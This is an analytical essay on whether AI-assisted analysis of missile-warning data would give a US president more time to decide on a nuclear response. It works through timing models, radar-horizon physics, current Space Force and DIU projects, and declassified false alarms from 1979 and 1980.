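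Chambers and colleagues wrote that flight time sets the limit in a large attack and that "even a perfect detection capability would buy only additional seconds or minutes." They thought such gains would do little to relieve the pressure on a president, except where an enemy was trying to kill the leadership, when a few extra minutes might allow the president to escape. They were writing mainly about sensors, but flight time also limits what can be gained from faster analysis of the sensor data.

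Their conclusion seems a little too quick. A couple of minutes is a small part of a half-hour flight, but the president has only some of that half-hour to decide. Someone with three minutes to decide whether to fire hundreds of nuclear weapons would have good reason to want two more. Chambers and colleagues also accept that the time saved by better warning could go to consulting advisers and comparing options, as Mineiro hopes.

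The same two minutes look most valuable when the president's window is shortest, which happens when the steps before the briefing take longest. But if Lewis's estimate is right and the assessment takes only three minutes, about 13 of the minutes before the briefing go to something other than detection and assessment. In that case, it is unclear whether the president would get the saved minutes at all.

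### Steps that run at the same time

In real command centers, some jobs overlap, but the formula adds up the time for each step as if it began only after the previous one finished. Whether a faster assessment gives the president more time depends on which jobs overlap.

Suppose it takes five minutes to find the president and connect the call. This figure is invented because nobody seems to have published a reliable one. If the staff start looking for the president only after NORAD has finished a three-minute assessment, the briefing can begin eight minutes after the first sensor report. If a machine does the assessment in one minute, the briefing can begin after six. The president gains all the time cut from the assessment, in this case two minutes.

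Now suppose the staff start looking for the president as soon as the first report arrives, while the analysts are still working, and it takes five minutes to get the president on the line. The assessment is ready after three minutes without the machine and after one minute with it. Because the assessment is ready before the president in both cases, the machine gives the president no extra time to decide, though the report may be better checked.

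In project scheduling, the critical path is the chain of jobs that determines the finishing time. Only shortening a job on that path brings the finish forward, because the result of any other job would just wait longer for the rest. In the overlapping example, convening is on the critical path and assessment is not, so reaching the president a minute sooner would add a minute to decision time, but faster assessment would add none. In the one-after-another example, both jobs are on the path, so saving a minute on either would add a minute.

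With both examples in the budget for a 30-minute flight, the president has 10.5 minutes to decide without the machine and 12.5 with it if the staff do the jobs one after another. If they do the jobs at the same time, the president has 13.5 minutes without the machine. With these numbers, making the call earlier gives the president more time than speeding up the analysis does, which is slightly awkward for advocates of AI. A command center that already makes the call early gains no time from a faster assessment.

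Whether assessment or convening takes longer can also vary from one emergency to another. If the data are confusing, the assessment might take eight minutes when the president is on the line after five. A machine that cut the assessment to five minutes would then give the president three more minutes to decide. Cutting it further would add nothing, because convening would still take five minutes. So the case for faster assessment is strongest when the signals are hard to interpret, which is also when assessing them quickly and well is hardest.

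Public descriptions suggest that much of the work overlaps. Chambers and colleagues describe officials going back and forth between assessing the situation and developing options, and reject the usual picture of a fixed sequence of steps. They say that advisers will probably have held their own conferences before the president joins. Blair wrote that warnings now travel through both NORAD and STRATCOM, and that STRATCOM tries to save time by activating the procedure before anyone has confirmed an attack, sometimes before a missile has left the ground. Later in the process, staff at the Pentagon command center listen to the president's conversation and start preparing the launch order before the president has made a final choice.

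But the overlap is probably not complete. Officers don't want to wake the president for every rocket a satellite detects, so they need at least some idea of what it is before they call. Kehler's description, in which more senior people join as the evidence gets stronger, fits an arrangement somewhere between the two examples. Suppose officers call the White House two minutes into a three-minute assessment, and it then takes five minutes to connect the president. The briefing can start after seven minutes. If a machine reached the same level of confidence in 40 seconds, the briefing could start after five minutes and 40 seconds, and the president would gain a minute and 20 seconds. Finishing the rest of the assessment faster would not bring the briefing forward, because that work happens while the president is being connected.

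## Which parts of attack characterization a machine can speed up

The last example assumed a machine that needs only 40 seconds to reach a level of confidence that takes officers two minutes. Whether such a machine is possible, as the third premise assumes, depends on what causes the delay. Faster software can cut the time spent on computation. Better software might also cut the time people spend checking what the computers report, by giving them less to check. Software can't shorten the rest of the delay, because officers have to wait for the missile to reach a certain point in its flight.

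### One missile, from launch to radar

The times below are rough estimates for one of the hundred Russian missiles, fired from a silo in southern Russia at the Great Plains, about 5,500 miles away. The satellite figure is the Union of Concerned Scientists' upper limit, and the radar figure comes from a calculation further down.

| Step | Time after launch | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| A satellite detects the plume | Up to 3 minutes | Physics |
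| Software links the detections into a track | Probably seconds more | Physics |
| Software compares the plume with those of known missiles | Probably seconds more | Computation, then human checking |
| The engines burn out | 3 to 5 minutes | Physics |
| Software predicts where the missile will land | Soon after burnout | Computation, then human checking |
| The radar in Greenland detects the missile | 7 to 8 minutes | Physics |

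A warning satellite cannot detect a missile that is still in its silo, and thick cloud can hide the plume for a while after launch. Once the sensor picks up the plume, sending the data faster would save almost no time. The data already reach the ground in less than a second, according to *Think fast*, an article from RTX, whose Raytheon business helped build the Space Force's new ground system.

Software can't identify a missile from a single observation of a bright spot. It needs several observations to work out where the spot started and which way it is moving. A faster processor can analyze each observation more quickly, but the software still has to wait for the sensor to make the next one.

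Matching the plume against known missiles is a better task for AI. A plume brightens and dims in a pattern that depends on the engines and when the stages separate. Agahi suggests that a system could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches. Machines should do this quickly. But if two missile types differ mainly in how long the second stage burns, nobody can tell them apart until it stops.

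The target also can't be predicted until the missile's engines stop, because the landing point depends on its speed and direction at that moment. On a 5,500-mile flight, a 1 percent difference in final speed moves the landing point by more than 200 miles, and a missile near the end of its burn can gain that 1 percent in a second or two. While the engines are running, software can determine that the missile is heading over the Arctic toward North America, but not whether it will land on a missile field or on a city two states away. The 1971 Minuteman burned for just under three minutes, and large liquid-fueled missiles burn for about five. Many Russian missiles also carry several warheads that separate after the main engines stop, so even a perfect prediction at burnout gives an area more than a list of targets.

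### The radar horizon

After burnout the missile has no bright plume to follow, and it coasts toward the ground radars. Hamre, Davison and Tarpgaard (1981), in *Strategic Command, Control, and Communications*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, give a range of 3,000 miles for the warning radars in Greenland, Alaska and the United Kingdom. The curve of the Earth prevents them from detecting this missile that far away. A beam pointed at the horizon would be about 1,000 miles above the ground after 3,000 miles, and the missile never climbs much above 800. More power or better software would not let the radars detect it any earlier.

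A missile at height *h* comes over the horizon when its distance from the radar, measured along the ground, falls to

d = R × arccos(R / (R + h))

where R is the radius of the Earth, about 3,960 miles, and the angle is in radians. The Greenland radar is roughly 3,300 miles from the silo. If the missile takes the path that needs the least energy, it meets this condition at a height of about 550 miles, when it is still 2,000 miles from the radar. That happens seven or eight minutes after launch. The British radar is closer to Russia's westernmost silos and could probably detect a missile from there after four or five minutes. A flatter path would delay detection, and a higher one would bring it forward.

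This delay matters because of dual phenomenology. The radars originally gave the first warning of an attack, but once the infrared satellites were in service, the radars' main job became confirming satellite reports, because satellites cover the launch areas directly while radars cover only the approaches. Hamre and colleagues wrote that the Defense Department required data from two different parts of the warning system for detection and confirmation. A Nautilus Institute essay on STRATCOM's missile warning instruction describes the practice a little differently, as a way to determine the threat level of a possible missile detected from space. Accounts of the rule may conflict because one sensor is enough to start the phone calls, but a second is needed to raise the threat level.

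A president who wants confirmation from both infrared sensors and radar has to wait for the radar. If crews took the full three minutes to detect the launch and met their three-minute target for a preliminary assessment, they would finish six minutes after launch, before the Greenland radar had detected anything. If a machine cut the assessment to a few seconds, the president could hear of the attack almost three minutes sooner. But that report would rest on infrared alone, and the radar's confirmation would come no earlier, so the president would still be unsure during the extra minutes.

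Radar would still be needed as a separate check even if AI could read the infrared data very well. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each kind of sensor wrongly indicates an attack on one night in a thousand. If the causes are unrelated, both will be wrong on the same night only one night in a million. Two programs analyzing the same infrared data don't give this protection, because the same false signal could make both report an attack.

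The United States is adding infrared satellites in low and medium orbits, some of which should be able to follow a missile after burnout. The extra tracking data, which software can't supply, would improve the predicted landing point before the radars detect anything. Having more satellites would also guard against a fault in any single one. But the new satellites also rely on infrared, so they would not replace radar as a check that uses a second physical effect.

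The delay is much shorter for a submarine missile fired near the coast. A missile launched 600 miles from a coastal radar clears the horizon at a height of about 45 miles, which it reaches within about two minutes. Radar confirmation could arrive almost as soon as the satellite report, so computation and human checking would make up most of the delay. Mineiro made her case with intercontinental missiles, but on this point it is stronger for submarine missiles. However, the 15-minute budget leaves the president so little time that the decision might still be very rushed even if a faster assessment made it possible.

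### What machines already do

Machines already do most of the computation in the present system, so any time saved has to be measured against that. Saltini and colleagues write that the system automatically generates an alert when sensor data cross a preset threshold, such as a large heat signature or a ballistic trajectory. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, say that early-warning systems use rule-based AI (programs that follow fixed rules) to identify a launch and its trajectory. The programs then send the result to human operators for validation.

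Nuclear planners have historically preferred programs like these because the same input always gives the same output and engineers can check how the program produced it. They are old-fashioned by the standards of current AI, but there is no reason to think they are slow, because working out a trajectory from a few dozen measurements is not hard for a computer.

Sensor fusion is already in use at NORAD, where a system called Pathfinder combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. The data used to stay in separate systems, so nobody at NORAD could see all of it together. Mishra and Reiner say Pathfinder has let operators assess threats faster, but they don't say by how much.

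Suppose a three-minute assessment consists of 10 seconds of computing and 170 seconds of people reading screens, calling the sensor sites and agreeing on a judgment. These numbers are invented, since nobody seems to have published the real split. Software that ran a hundred times faster would save just under 10 seconds. To save two minutes, new software would have to shorten the human part by giving officers either fewer things to check or better evidence for each one. The account from RTX also suggests this, since it describes the data arriving almost instantly and then stresses the operator's ability to understand what is on the screen.

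### What the current projects have reported

Most of the events a warning crew examines are not missiles. Space Systems Command, which buys satellites and ground equipment for the Space Force, says that personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, or about one every seven minutes. It also says there are some 1,200 false alarms for every real event, which would mean only five or six real events a month. Satellite launches are more frequent than that, so the two figures probably don't cover the same kinds of events. But crews clearly have a lot to sort through, and the load may have grown. CSIS's *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)* reports 8,000 infrared events for all of 2014, though that total may be based on different criteria.

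Northrop Grumman, a defense contractor, has developed machine-learning software to deal with this. John Stengel, a director at the company, told C4ISRNET in January 2024 that the software compares each object's speed, shape, altitude and other features with profiles of real missiles, then marks the objects that don't seem to fit. Reim reports in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that the algorithms remove 80 percent of the false tracks from the system's geosynchronous satellites, and that the plan was to start using them in 2025.

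An 80 percent cut would leave about 240 false alarms for each real event instead of 1,200. If the whole monthly load also fell by 80 percent, a crew would have a new object to examine about every half hour.

It's harder to say how this would affect the time it takes to assess an attack. Stengel said the software would still present a doubtful object to the operator, who would make the decision. The crew saves little work if the operator examines every object the software has marked as false, but skipping those objects means relying on the software never to reject a real missile. Even without the software, a hundred plumes rising together from known silos would be hard to mistake for sunlight on a cloud. The software may be most useful when there is no attack, because it would leave crews less tired and less used to dismissing alarms.

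Better satellites will also offset some of the time that machines save. Stengel noted that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks. In a sponsored interview published by Breaking Defense (2024), a speaker named Simenc said the newer warning satellites produce more detections, tracks and false alarms than the old ones. Crews may need machine learning just to keep the assessment at three minutes.

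The Space Force's new ground system, FORGE, has to process all this data. A warning squadron at Buckley accepted the system's second delivery on September 23, 2025. Space Operations Command said the delivery would improve the "speed, accuracy, and cyber-resilience" of missile warning, and an officer quoted by Space Systems Command promised "faster threat detection," but neither gave a number. Another officer in the same announcement spoke of "faster development timelines," which refers to how quickly engineers can update the software, not how quickly anyone can assess an attack.

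The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, has set the most specific target. In September 2026 it asked companies for software that would combine radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports into a continuously updated account of space and missile threats. According to Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, the unit wants results displayed within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two.

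The five-second figure is a requirement for a system that companies have yet to deliver. It covers only the time between the data arriving and the result appearing on a screen, so it leaves out the wait for burnout and for the radar horizon, as well as the time someone needs to read the result. The time saved also depends on how long existing tools take, which the article doesn't include. Contractors are supposed to show significant improvements in speed and accuracy over those tools, so the Pentagon may eventually have the comparison that is missing from the public debate.

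Two other details in Peck's account matter more for the human part of the delay. The software should attach a confidence score to each alert, which might help an officer decide what to check first. It should also be able to run with an analyst making each decision, with a person supervising, or automatically. Only the first of these settings resembles how NORAD assesses a missile attack now. A time measured in the automatic setting would be little help in estimating how long the same job takes when an analyst has to agree.

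The unit's project is mainly about missile defense, as is much of the current enthusiasm for AI in this area. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior military leaders see a key role for AI in Golden Dome's command and control. Space Systems Command says missile defenses must be combined with AI to counter fast, maneuvering threats. It plans to demonstrate space-based interceptors by 2028, including some meant to hit a missile while its engines are still burning. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors* describes a related search, begun in February, for sensors that can tell decoys from real missiles.

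Seconds matter far more when intercepting a missile than when a president is deciding how to respond. There is no time for a conference call before launching a weapon that has to reach a missile during a three-minute burn, and if the software is wrong, the military may have wasted an interceptor. It is therefore reasonable to automate more of missile defense than of nuclear warning. But a fast interception system would not be evidence that NORAD's commander could reach a judgment any faster.

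Defence Connect's *Saber Astronautics AI ‘Digital Guardian’ cuts space threat analysis from an hour* describes Windu, software now in use with the US Space Force that tracks and predicts the movements of objects in orbit. It reportedly reduces an hour's analysis to seconds. Faster software could not save that much time in missile warning, because the warheads would land before an hour-long analysis was finished.

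None of these accounts gives a figure, in seconds or minutes, for the time AI has saved in characterizing a missile attack. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* says that AI could process large volumes of sensor data and so provide "more time to decision-makers," but it gives no figure either. Classified tests may have produced such a figure. The public evidence so far is much stronger for the claim that AI reduces false tracks than for the claim that it gives leaders more time.

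A figure may not appear soon. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in June that AI for nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They said the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, although some nuclear projects continued, including in cybersecurity. This is slightly at odds with STRATCOM's 2025 posture statement, in which, according to Saltini and colleagues, Cotton called AI "central" to modernizing NC3. Both could be accurate, since STRATCOM may badly want AI while the rest of the department has more urgent uses for it.

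### The harder attacks

Proponents can fairly answer much of this by saying that the imagined launch is too easy to assess. A hundred missiles leave known silos at about the same time and fly predictable paths to one region, a pattern that people and fixed rules can probably recognize quickly. AI might save much more time in an attack that used many kinds of missile or came in the middle of a conventional war.

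The number of missiles in a large attack is one reason a machine could help. Suppose four operators each need 10 seconds to check a track. They would get through 20 missiles in 50 seconds, but 100 would take more than four minutes. Software that grouped the launches by field, type and direction could let them check a few groups instead. Existing tools seem to have trouble with crowded skies, since the Defense Innovation Unit complained that they struggle to distinguish objects flying close together.

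However, NORAD's commander doesn't need a check on every missile to conclude that an attack is under way. A dozen good tracks from a dozen silos would be enough. The remaining tracks show how large the attack is and what it will hit, which could affect the president's reply. In 1981, the government wanted better warning radars so that a president could fit the response to the attack. Congress's analysts, Hamre and colleagues, concluded that the investment would give the president more information "but not more time for making a decision." Software that sorts the later tracks might well have the same effect.

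AI could save more time when nuclear and conventional launches are mixed. If Russia were firing conventional missiles every day during a war, crews would have to pick out the few that might be nuclear and heading for North America, and an assessment that normally takes three minutes could take much longer. Plume matching and trajectory prediction could quickly rule out most of the regional missiles. But if a type of missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, these methods could not show which one it carried. Agahi also notes that judging whether a launch is a genuine threat takes political and military context that AI may lack.

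Software might also catch faults in the warning system itself. Agahi suggests that AI could look for unusual patterns in sensor readings that point to broken equipment or bad data. In the two false alarms that took crews eight minutes to resolve, a program that found the problem in one minute would have saved seven. This is the largest saving that the public record makes plausible. But the main benefit would be stopping a false alarm before anyone called the president, rather than giving the president longer to decide about a real attack.

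Faster software would help less with maneuvering weapons than it might seem. A glide vehicle separates from its rocket and then steers through the upper atmosphere, so its landing point can keep changing until late in the flight. Software can update the prediction constantly, and would surely do so better than a person. But a vehicle gliding at a height of 30 miles comes over a ground radar's horizon only when it is about 500 miles away, and at three miles a second it covers that distance in less than three minutes. Radar confirmation would therefore come much later than for an ordinary missile. The new low-orbit satellites would probably help more than any program, because they can look for the vehicle in the part of its flight that ground radars cannot cover.

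## Conferencing and human judgment as the slower step

Even if a machine finishes characterizing an attack two minutes sooner, the second premise also requires that no other step use up those minutes. Finding the president could take that time, as could a discussion among officers about whether to believe their screens. There has never been a real missile attack on the United States, so the best available evidence on timing comes from false alarms, in which officers went through the early steps without knowing at first that nothing was coming.

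Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) give the fullest official account in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. They investigated after NORAD's equipment twice indicated a Soviet attack in the first week of June 1980.

### Three levels of conference

Four command posts shared the warning data in 1980. They were NORAD, the Pentagon command center, its alternate in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which then ran the bombers and the silo-based missiles. When the data looked threatening or unclear, the four posts joined a call, which could go through three levels:

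- In a missile display conference, the duty officers compared what they were seeing. It ended when NORAD's commander judged that the data did or did not show a threat to North America.
- If the commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It also set off the first steps to protect the forces.
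- If the threat persisted, a missile attack conference brought in all the senior officials, including the president.

Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences from January 1979 to the end of June 1980.

| Type of conference | 1979 | First half of 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
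| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

This comes to about seven display conferences a day. A possible threat to North America came up about twice a week, and a threat assessment conference took place about once every four or five months. Nobody had held a missile attack conference in those years or before.

The duty officers therefore had constant practice at judging odd data, while the chairman could expect a real call two or three times a year and no president had ever had one. Faster characterization would mostly speed up the step that people had practiced most. The counts can't show how long it would take to bring in a president, because nobody had done it in a real alert.

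### The alarm of 3 June 1980

NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by continuously sending them messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In late May a cheap computer chip began turning some of the zeros into twos at random. The chip was in the equipment that packaged the messages after the main computer had finished its analysis, so the fault did not affect the sensors or the analysis. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and looked normal, and its officers could not see what they were sending to the other command posts.

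Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), a website run by the researcher Pavel Podvig, combines the senators' report with declassified papers into one timeline. Many of the clock times come from one of those papers, a set of NORAD talking points, Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980). The sources disagree by about a minute in places. The table counts from the first false display, at about 2:25 a.m. in Washington.

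| Minute | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows two submarine missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200 |
| 2 | SAC sends its bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 3 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 4 | With its screen clear again, SAC has the crews shut down their engines but stay aboard |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles |
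| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer opens a missile display conference |
| 15 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 24 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 29 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

The displays changed within seconds, and people then spent half an hour deciding what to do about them. Air Force personnel gave Hart and Goldwater three reasons for rejecting the data: no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not follow any sequence that a real launch would produce, and the displays at different command posts did not match.

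An officer could check the sensors almost at a glance. The same boards showed the sensor reports and the computer's output, according to *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memorandum to President Carter. Noticing that the numbers made no sense took longer, because officers had to watch them change. At one point a display showed 220 land-based missiles, all as having already landed. Officers had to talk to each other to find out that the other command posts had different numbers.

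Harold Brown, the defense secretary, told President Carter in *False Missile Alerts* (1980) that the right people had recognized the data as false within two or three minutes. Most of the remaining half-hour went to finding the source of the data and getting everyone to agree formally that there was no attack.

It isn't clear why this took so long. Hart and Goldwater write that the Pentagon's duty officer convened the threat assessment conference "as a way of terminating the incident" and making sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation far too generous, since staff at the command posts were already convinced that the data were wrong. He sees no good reason for even the first conference. The larger conference also caused the Pacific Command's aircraft to take off, 11 minutes after NORAD first said the information was false.

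The timeline suggests that people can take much longer to agree on a conclusion than to reach it. It is weaker evidence of how long officers would have needed to recognize a real attack, even though the alarm happened to last 32 minutes, about as long as a missile takes to fly from Russia. Once the officers believed the data were false, they had little reason to hurry, and in a real attack the satellites would have reported launches directly to all four command posts.

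People still disagree about how dangerous the alarm was. The senators wrote that the country had not come close to unleashing nuclear war, and a commentary in Warrior Maven cites their report to argue that talk of a near miss is greatly exaggerated. But in 1985 testimony about the false warnings of this period, the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions."

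### The same fault three days later

The fault returned on 6 June, while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to try to reproduce it. SAC's screen showed 2,000 land-based missiles. Within seconds the Pentagon's screen showed six and the Maryland center's showed 2,020. After the first alarm, engineers had installed a program to catch this kind of error, but it didn't work.

The officers did much better than the program, and much better than they had three days earlier.

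| Interval | 3 June | 6 June |
|---|---|---|
| From the Pentagon's first false display to the display conference | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| From the start of that conference to NORAD's formal "no" | 15 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| From the first false display anywhere to the end of the last conference | 32 minutes | 4 minutes |

This time the duty officers settled the matter without a threat assessment conference, as the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records. SAC was more cautious and did not end its alert until 17 minutes after the first display.

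The computers were the same and the new program had failed, so better computing can't explain the improvement. The officers now knew about the fault, NORAD was expecting it, and they had a better way to talk. A fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980), Carter's national security adviser, sent to the Pentagon on 5 June describes the new "Voice Tell" system, in which the command centers kept a secure telephone line open so that people could overrule a false display immediately.

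It's impossible to tell how much each of these helped, and two alarms are a very small sample. NORAD had judged the data false within about a minute of the first conference on 3 June, so its judgment was not much faster the second time. The main time saving came from getting the others to accept that judgment sooner.

### What took the time in other alarms

The alarm of 9 November 1979 was more convincing. A test scenario of a mass Soviet attack entered NORAD's live warning system and appeared on the other command posts' screens. Press reports blamed a training tape loaded by mistake, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion. Test software had somehow crossed into the live displays, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure.

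The scenario imitated a plausible attack, so the numbers were not obviously random, and the posts were not seeing very different things. The best evidence against an attack was that the sensors showed nothing. Harold Brown's report to Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*, says that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within 60 seconds and that NORAD began to notice them after about a minute. It took them just under six minutes to establish conclusively that the warning was false. Blair gives eight minutes for this alarm.

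On either figure, most of the time passed after the first doubts arose. Satellites and radars were working normally, but the officers had to confirm that these sensors had detected no missiles and that the screen was wrong. Meanwhile, ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Carter wrote on Brown's report that the alarm "should have been reported to me immediately," according to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*, a State Department collection of documents.

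In two other alarms, officers waited to see what the object would do. On 3 October 1979 a radar on the West Coast tracked what appeared to be a submarine missile that would land off Oregon. It was an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, was on the call at four in the morning and described it the same day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). NORAD repeatedly said it had high confidence in the system. The Pentagon's duty officer considered bringing in Brzezinski, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, but decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

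Odom's memorandum contains the best evidence against the idea that conferencing is the slow step. He told Brzezinski that the White House switchboard could have put him and the president on the line "instantly," but that they would have had "only the uncertain data," on which nobody could have made a confident decision.

The other case was in March 1980, when the Soviet Union fired submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. The area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reports that he was on the call within a minute. The call ended after five minutes, when officers had worked out that the missiles were coming down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east. A faster computer might have saved some of that time, but the prediction also had to wait until the missiles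 had flown far enough.

In an earlier alarm, described in Odom's *Daily Report Item* (1978), the White House switchboard joined in the same minute the conference began. The call lasted seven minutes, until NORAD found a mistake in a radar's computer system. These memoranda show that staff could connect quickly with people who were on call and expecting such calls, but not that anyone could have connected the president as quickly. When Odom wrote "instantly", he was making a claim about what the switchboard could do, not reporting a measured time.

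The best-known alarm to reach a head of state came in January 1995, when Russian radar crews detected a research rocket launched from Norway to study the northern lights. By most accounts the warning went up to Boris Yeltsin, who opened his nuclear briefcase and spoke with his military chiefs while officers tracked the rocket. After several minutes the officers could tell that it was not heading for Russia. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

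Most of the time in that alarm seems to have gone to watching the rocket's path, and officials did not have to wait until the path was clear to bring in the president. A notice passed to the right office would have saved more time than any improvement in the analysis. Some specialists doubt the episode was as dangerous as later retellings suggest, and the public timings are too rough for a minute-by-minute comparison with the American alarms.

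### The night call to Brzezinski

In his memoirs, Robert Gates, who served on Carter's National Security Council staff and later became defense secretary, tells a famous story about the last step before a warning reaches the president. In the National Security Archive's quotation, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that some 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He told Odom he would wait for a second call confirming the launch and the targets before he called Carter. The second call put the number at 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom called again to say that the other warning systems showed no launches.

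Gates blamed exercise tapes, and the Archive dates the call to 9 November 1979. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, places it on 3 June 1980, as does the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*. June seems more likely, though the evidence doesn't settle it. The June alarm certainly happened in the middle of the night, and its false displays of 200, 220 and 2,020 missiles are close to the numbers in the story. Accounts of the November alarm disagree about the hour. UPI (2019) puts it at 3 a.m., but a news report from the time, listed as NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), says only that it happened in the morning. Gates may have described the June call but given the cause of the November alarm.

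If the call was in June, Odom probably rang during the threat assessment conference, since the White House normally joined at that level. By then the duty officers had disbelieved the data for about 20 minutes. Brzezinski would have been getting ready to wake the president about an attack that the command posts had already rejected. Faster analysis would not have helped him, because he needed someone to pass on their conclusion.

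Whichever date is right, though, the story partly supports Mineiro, because Brzezinski chose to wait for confirmation before calling Carter. If officials behave like that, time spent on assessment delays the president's decision.

### Reaching people and convincing them

Blair wrote in 2018 that over the previous decade, missile launches by North Korea and other countries, or preparations for them, had set off emergency conferences. In these incidents and in exercises, the calls often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes none of them joined, which left the president alone with the head of STRATCOM. Blair also reported that presidents had several times been told of an ambiguous threat while it was still developing, which he said had not happened even in the worst Cold War alarms.

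Blair gives no count or times for these failures, so it's hard to know how typical they were. They also didn't necessarily leave the president with less time. A president could go ahead without the defense secretary's advice and lose no time, but waiting for the secretary to pick up the phone would use up time and might forfeit the chance to use the silo-based missiles. Knowing the incoming missiles' targets a minute sooner would not have made an absent adviser answer, though it might have let the staff start calling earlier.

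The time needed to convene the conference depends mostly on where people are. The president may be asleep, on a stage or in a car, and Blair warns that secure communications are far less reliable when the president is traveling or on the way to a shelter. Military aides and communications staff stay close by to shorten the delay, but they can't eliminate it. The delay will be longest in a surprise attack, because in a crisis the officials would probably already be together or near a secure phone.

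A briefing also has a minimum length, because the president has to be able to follow it. At an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, the 30-second briefing that Blair describes has room for about 75 words. Even if a computer produced the facts in one second, the STRATCOM commander could not explain them much faster. The computer might help the commander choose better words or replace some of them with a clear map, but that would save little time in so short a briefing.

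Judging, by contrast, takes time because people usually decide whether to believe a machine by checking with someone who has another source of information. Some of the delay is deliberate. Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the commander who decides whether the country is under attack separate from the one responsible for responding. They noted that everyone they asked agreed, but that hardly anyone had formally studied the question. The separation means that at least two organizations have to talk to each other under pressure. Combining the jobs could save time but would remove an independent opinion.

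The military's response to the June alarms also added to the human work. Before the alarms, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the crews on any indication of an attack. Afterward, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors. The change deliberately made SAC slower to react to a false display.

Officers may also be slow because their procedures give them no way to say that they simply don't believe a warning. Podvig suggests that it might have helped if the checklist had let officers report that the system was behaving strangely and nobody knew why. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the crews could have handled a real attack if an enemy had first fed false data into the system. Much of the time available for a decision could have passed while officers looked for the source of the false data and real missiles were in flight.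 Faster analysis might help them pick out the real missiles, but only if they could tell which data to trust.

None of the alarms was a real attack, and assessing a real one could take less or more time. In November 1979 and June 1980 the sensors contradicted the computers, a conflict that officers might not face in a real attack. If satellites and then radars all reported missiles, they might agree sooner. But officers who have seen hundreds of harmless alarms might find it easier to dismiss one than to tell a president that this one is real. The public record has times only for rejecting a warning, and the American records are from more than 45 years ago, when the computers and communications were very different.

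### Where software could still save time

The June 1980 fault was the kind that machines handle well. Many communication systems protect a message with a checksum, a short number that the sending computer calculates from the contents and attaches to the end. The receiving computer repeats the calculation. If its answer is different, the message has changed on the way and the computer can reject it. If NORAD's main computer had attached a checksum before the message reached the faulty chip, SAC's computer could have rejected the false count before anyone saw it.

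NORAD added checks of this kind afterward, along with a display of what it was sending out and an alarm that sounded if it sent an attack message. GAO judged in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* that the changes should prevent a repeat of the June alarms. In 1985, however, GAO found that false events were still occurring, and that NORAD's computers and those of the other commands did not process data identically.

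A checksum, which doesn't need AI, could have saved the duty officers half an hour on 3 June without characterizing missiles any faster. A program that compared all four command posts' screens with the sensor reports would also have been useful. Within the first minute, it could have shown everyone that missiles appeared only on SAC's screens and that no sensor data supported them. This would have sped up the assessment by testing whether there was anything to characterize. In a real attack, the same program could show just as quickly that the screens and sensors agreed, so officers could call the president sooner.

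The October 1979 alarm is a better example for advocates of faster characterization. Software that matched the radar track against a catalog of objects in orbit might have recognized the old rocket body within seconds. A program might also have narrowed down the landing area of the Soviet missiles in March 1980 that quickly. If officers were waiting for such an answer before calling the president, the president would gain the time saved.

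Software might also help with the conference. It could track where the participants are, call them all at once over several channels, and move on to a deputy when someone doesn't answer. It could show latecomers the sensor reports, NORAD's conclusion and who disagrees, so that nobody has to explain it again. On 3 June, a shared record of NORAD's first assessment of "false" might have made the second conference unnecessary. A program could also lay out the strike options more clearly, which is closer to what Cotton had in mind than to Mineiro's argument.

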